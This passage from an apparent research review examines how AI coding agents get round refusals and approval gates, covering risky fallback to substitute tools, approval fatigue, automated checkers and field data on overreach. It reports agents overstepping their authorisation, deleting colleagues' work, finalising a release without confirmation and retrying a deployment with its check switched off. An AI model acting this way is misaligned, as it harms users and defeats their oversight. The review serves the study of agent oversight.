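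These percentages aren't rates of substitution. Only an instruction blocked the forbidden tool, which is the weakest of the three steps in the machine safety standards, and the permitted tool failed because of a fault. An agent that gave up still received the next message and had to refuse again, up to 13 times in all. A real employee might push an agent once or twice, so the figures from tests without pressure are closer to ordinary work, though they still describe only situations where the permitted tool never works.

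Agents can also cause harm by using a substitute tool that nobody has forbidden. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this risky fallback in their study *Recovery Gone Too Far*, which Lian and colleagues summarise. An ordinary fault, such as a request limit, stops the agent's first tool, and the agent turns to a substitute. Whether the substitute is acceptable depends on the circumstances. For example, forcing an upload to a shared code repository is harmless if nobody else has changed the repository, but otherwise the upload may delete a colleague's work. Agents overstepped in 23% to 97% of the risky scenarios, though that range does not show whether more capable models did better. Wang, Wu and colleagues propose a monitor that holds back the substitute action once so the agent can reconsider.

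No gate blocked the agent in these scenarios, so risky fallback is not strictly substitution. But it suggests that relying on the agent to recognise a harmful effect is unsafe. An agent that overlooks a colleague's changes could just as easily overlook who can read a shared folder.

Faults can also leave a task without a protection it was supposed to include. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in *The Detour Is the Danger*. When the protective step failed, agents went on without a required protection in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 runs with random faults. The agents still completed the task in 39 of these 50 unprotected runs.

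### Simulated tools, unclear refusals and scoring

Several of these studies use simulated tools, which let researchers test dangerous actions safely and repeat them exactly. But a model may notice that the setting is artificial. It could then behave better than it would in real use, or treat the scenario as a puzzle in which the tool that works must be the answer. *PropensityBench* seems especially likely to be treated as a puzzle, because one tool fails every time and the model is told in its instructions that the other would achieve the same result. The bias could go either way, so the simulated rates are better for comparing conditions within a study than for predicting what agents will do in a company. *Boundary-Bench* and the study by Kaynar and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using real operating systems, but neither tests a refusal by a person.

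The age and size of the models also matter. The *PropensityBench* models date from 2024 and 2025, and most of those in Munirathinam's experiments are no newer. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so they can probably find more ways around a block. It is unclear whether they have also become more likely to accept a refusal, though the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that this differs between developers.

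It is also often unclear whether an agent knew it had been refused. *Boundary-Bench* returned bare error codes, which gave the agent little information, and in Munirathinam's main experiment the agent did not mention a notice inside a command's output. The harness can also make results harder to interpret. Woo and colleagues describe a plugin for Google's agent toolkit that retries a failed tool up to three times and prompts the model to reflect on the error. If such a plugin treats a denial as a failure, it causes some of the repeated attempts, which would occur with any model. Researchers testing for substitution should therefore tell the agent plainly that it has been refused and what the refusal covers, and report the harness settings along with the model.

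Scoring is also a problem because many benchmarks reward any recovery that completes the task. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) gives agents tasks on a real server for software projects and includes a case in which an agent loses permission partway through. Full success requires the finished result, so an agent that stops and reports the denial fails, even though *AgentFaultBench* acknowledges that stopping may be appropriate. *When Tools Fail* instructs agents to complete every part of the task and to stop only if no available tool or approach can do a necessary step. This makes sense for a broken tool, but an agent that followed the same instruction after an email was refused would have to try the shared folder.

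Some benchmarks count stopping itself as a fault. *ComplexMCP* (2026) uses the term "strategic defeatism" for agents that abandon a task after a temporary tool error, and found it particularly often in GPT-5. The criticism is fair, since a second attempt might have worked, but a developer who trained a model to score higher on such tests could also teach it to keep going after a denial. Benchmarks could reduce that risk by marking which failures are denials and giving full credit to an agent that responds to a denial by stopping and telling the user why.

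## Approval prompts in deployed coding agents

Figures from coding agents in daily use give some evidence of how people behave when they work with an approval gate every day, which laboratory tests cannot show. Many of these figures come from the companies that sell the agents, and most describe the people answering the prompts rather than the agents.

### Allowed, prompted and denied actions

Anthropic's Claude Code applies three kinds of rule. A deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule makes the agent wait for a person, and an allow rule lets the action run. According to Anthropic, the program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. A company that denies all commands for a cloud service therefore cannot allow one harmless command as an exception. When no rule matches and a person is reviewing actions, the outcome depends on the type of action,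 as Anthropic's *Configure permissions* sets out:

| Action | Needs approval? | How long "don't ask again" lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | no | not applicable |
| Running a shell command | yes, apart from some read-only commands | permanently, for that command in that project |
| Editing a file | yes | until the session ends |

The last column describes a *standing permission*, an approval that also covers later actions. If a user lets the agent run a project's tests and chooses "don't ask again", later sessions in that project run the test command without a prompt. That adds one command to the allowed class. A rule that allows any Python program adds far more, because the agent writes the programs and could write one that copies the July list into the shared folder.

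These rules match the text of a command, so Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule is not a security boundary around the program it names. For a firm limit, the company recommends a *sandbox*, in which the operating system restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach.

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a sandbox that determines where Codex can write and whether it can use the network. The agent needs approval to act outside the sandbox, and the user can approve an action once or that type of action for the whole session.

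Both products can also let a second model decide whether to approve an action. In Claude Code's *auto mode*, most file reads and edits inside the project need no review, and a checker model judges most other actions. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions in current versions. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because such a rule would let the riskiest commands skip the checker.

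### How users weaken the gate

In August 2026, as it prepared to make auto mode the default, Anthropic published figures on how people used the prompts.

| What users did | Share | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the request | 97% | permission prompts |
| Rejected the plan | 39% | plans the agent submitted for approval |
| Wrote a rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% | active command-line users |
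| Turned prompts off, or chose "don't ask again" for a shell command, at least once | 62% | users |
| Started with prompts switched off | 25% | interactive sessions |

The 97% approval rate does not prove that people approve without reading, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97 of every 100 were harmless. Anthropic points to the contrast with plans, which users reject much more often. But the option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", which lets the user ask for changes, so many of those rejections are probably requests for revisions.

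The shell rules are clearer evidence. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect. If these are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule let the agent run almost anything without approval. If they are shares of the people who wrote rules, about a quarter of all users did. Either way, the practice grew by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

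With deployed coding agents, users themselves defeat the approval gate, much as an operator tapes down a door switch, and their motive seems similar. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 field reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, which the paper attributes to the hundreds of prompts per session they would otherwise have to answer. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files. People are more likely to report a problem than an uneventful session, so these counts don't show how often either happens in general use.

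Anthropic's percentages are not comparable with the machine surveys' rates either, because they count users, prompts and sessions. A user who wrote one rule for one project counts towards the 49.5% even if prompts still appear everywhere else. A small group of heavy users could also account for most of the 25% of sessions. Some of those sessions presumably ran in isolated containers, where Anthropic intends the mode that switches off prompts to be used. Using it there is more like removing the guard from a machine in an empty, locked room. An administrator can disable the mode for a whole organisation, so a company that knowingly leaves it on everywhere tolerates defeat in roughly the sense the machine surveys use.

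### How often people catch a dangerous command

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about their habits. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. People may overstate how careful they are, so actual review habits could be worse.

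Anthropic tested behaviour directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. People stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The automated checker stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's counts of where the two disagreed make it possible to fill in the rest:

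| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 |

People stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker let through. Requiring approval from both the checker and a person would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few prompts a day might add more.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits *approval fatigue*, in which attention falls as prompts accumulate. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been approving quickly from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

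Anthropic sells the product that the study favours, and it used the result to justify a change to that product. The testers worked in an artificial environment on code that was not their own, so they had little to lose. Developers protecting their own projects might refuse more often. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the checker blocked in this study, which matters because a checker that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command.

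People did much better than Anthropic's testers in an independent study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. The prompts described each action in plain language, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, and more than a third concerned something the user had not requested. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single technical command among many routine ones, which probably explains much of the difference.

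A second group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. This group stopped only 39.6% of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 that went ahead, participants approved 133 at the prompt. Broad permissions were not the main reason, since participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The comparison between groups is not fully randomised, because Yan assigned the last people recruited to this group. Approval is also not always a mistake, since a traveller may be glad that the assistant offers to confirm a flight.

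### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to those in auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

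Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to production systems. Users who follow that advice do their riskiest work with manual approval, which would raise the manual figure even if both modes were equally safe.

The percentages also exclude unflagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 400 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 9.6 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate despite its lower percentage among flagged sessions. These flagging rates are invented, as Anthropic did not publish the real ones.

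### Automated checkers and unstated limits

Clearly dangerous commands are an easy test for a checker. Anthropic had earlier tested its checker on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the checker missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

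Outside developers have asked for independent evidence. Willison (2026), for instance, wanted more confirmation of the August post's results on malicious instructions hidden in content that the agent reads. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the separate question of whether checkers keep agents within their authorisation in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions. In one, the user wants old experiment files deleted but does not mention that colleagues' files must stay.

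| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions the checker approved | 13 of 24 (54%) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| Share approved on a recheck with the limits stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Tasks that ended with out-of-scope changes | 13 of 128 | 54 of 128 | 24 of 128 |
| The same, after a rerun with the limits stated | 0 of 128 | 0 of 128 | 0 of 128 |

The first row makes the checkers look worse than they were. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output, so the checker had no access to it. Once the researchers stated the limits, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. These statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be.

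In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a benchmark of harmless tasks, removing the sentence that stated the permitted scope raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). A plain instruction worked well here, probably because the agents would not otherwise have known the limits and had no refusal to get around. It may work less well when an agent knows the limit and cannot finish the task within it.

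OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that can approve or deny Codex's requests to cross the sandbox boundary. On internal work from March 2026, this reviewer approved 99.1% of such requests. Counting the actions that stayed inside the sandbox, 99.93% of all actions went ahead, which implies that about 8% of actions reached the reviewer. These figures mainly show how rarely the reviewer interrupts work. OpenAI measured it against requests that users had approved, so the 99.1% is not evidence of how well it stops harmful ones.

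In a passage quoted by Claw Times, OpenAI says it keeps the reviewer separate because optimising the main agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. That pressure is also relevant to substitution.

### Agents that exceed their authorisation in real use

Deciding whether an agent exceeded its authorisation requires a standard for what the user authorised. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses the "effective mandate", the scope that a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. An agent can exceed this mandate without breaking any written rule.

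The agent at Anthropic that turned to a public site after a failed upload overstepped in this way, though it was responding to a fault, not a denial. In another case from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment failed an automatic check and the agent tried to defeat the check by retrying with it turned off, which is closer to ignoring a refusal.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions from developers who had made their logs public. They identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38.3% of these episodes and had gone beyond the request in 10.2%.

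Neither percentage is a rate of unauthorised action per session, because the constraints include instructions about how to write the code as well as limits on what the agent may do, and an episode appears only if the developer noticed and complained. Most episodes only created extra work for the developer and reduced their trust. Eleven caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent crossed an explicit authorisation boundary, for example by finalising a release without confirmation. Episodes became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints made up a growing share of them.

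Users seem to control these agents mainly by correcting them after they act. *SWE-chat* (2026), one of the two session datasets Tang and colleagues used, reports that users pushed back in 45.7% of turns but interrupted the agent in only 4.5%. Later correction works for a bad edit, which the developer can undo, but not for leaked customer records.

### What the agent does after a refusal

In Claude Code, when a user refuses a request without comment, the agent normally stops until the next instruction. If the user adds a reason, the agent receives it and continues. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. In the customer-records example, the manager could then specify whether the objection is to sending the list by email or to the call centre having it at all.

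In auto mode, the agent usually continues after a block, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes as redirecting it to a different approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Successful substitution doesn't count towards either limit, because it isn't blocked. As Anthropic first described it, auto mode ended unattended runs that reached a limit. According to the current documentation, the agent in these runs continues without the blocked action, which leaves more opportunity for substitution.

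Anthropic reports that after a block the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. It has not published how often the new approach produces the effect that the checker blocked. Lian and colleagues' laboratory rates of 3% to 30% suggest that this is worth measuring. There should be plenty of cases to examine, because about 10% of sessions since mid-May at Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, included a denial.

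### The missing measurement

No one has published field data on how an agent's use of ungated actions changes when a company adds a gate. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, testing Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something (36.8%) never reached the checker because the system treated them as permitted file edits. This measures how much the gate leaves uncovered, but not how much it causes agents to switch to ungated actions.

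A company could measure substitution by turning a gate on for a random half of its sessions and logging every action in both halves, including the ungated ones. The log would also have to record the effect, such as who can read the list at the end. Suppose the results for the customer records were as follows:

| Per 100 tasks | Gate off | Gate on |
|---|---|---|
| List sent by email | 60 | 20 |
| List copied to the shared folder | 10 | 30 |
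| Outsiders can read the list | 70 | 50 |

Copying rose by 20 with the gate in place, so half of the 40 leaks that appear in the gate's log as prevented happened through copying instead. The other 10 copies would have happened anyway, based on the sessions without the gate.

Anthropic's change of default in August 2026 cannot substitute for such an experiment. It replaced one gate with another and suspended users' broadest standing permissions at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison could not separate the effects of the two changes. An experiment would also need to record each user's settings, because a user who has allowed every shell command has removed much of the gate from the half of sessions where it is supposed to be on.
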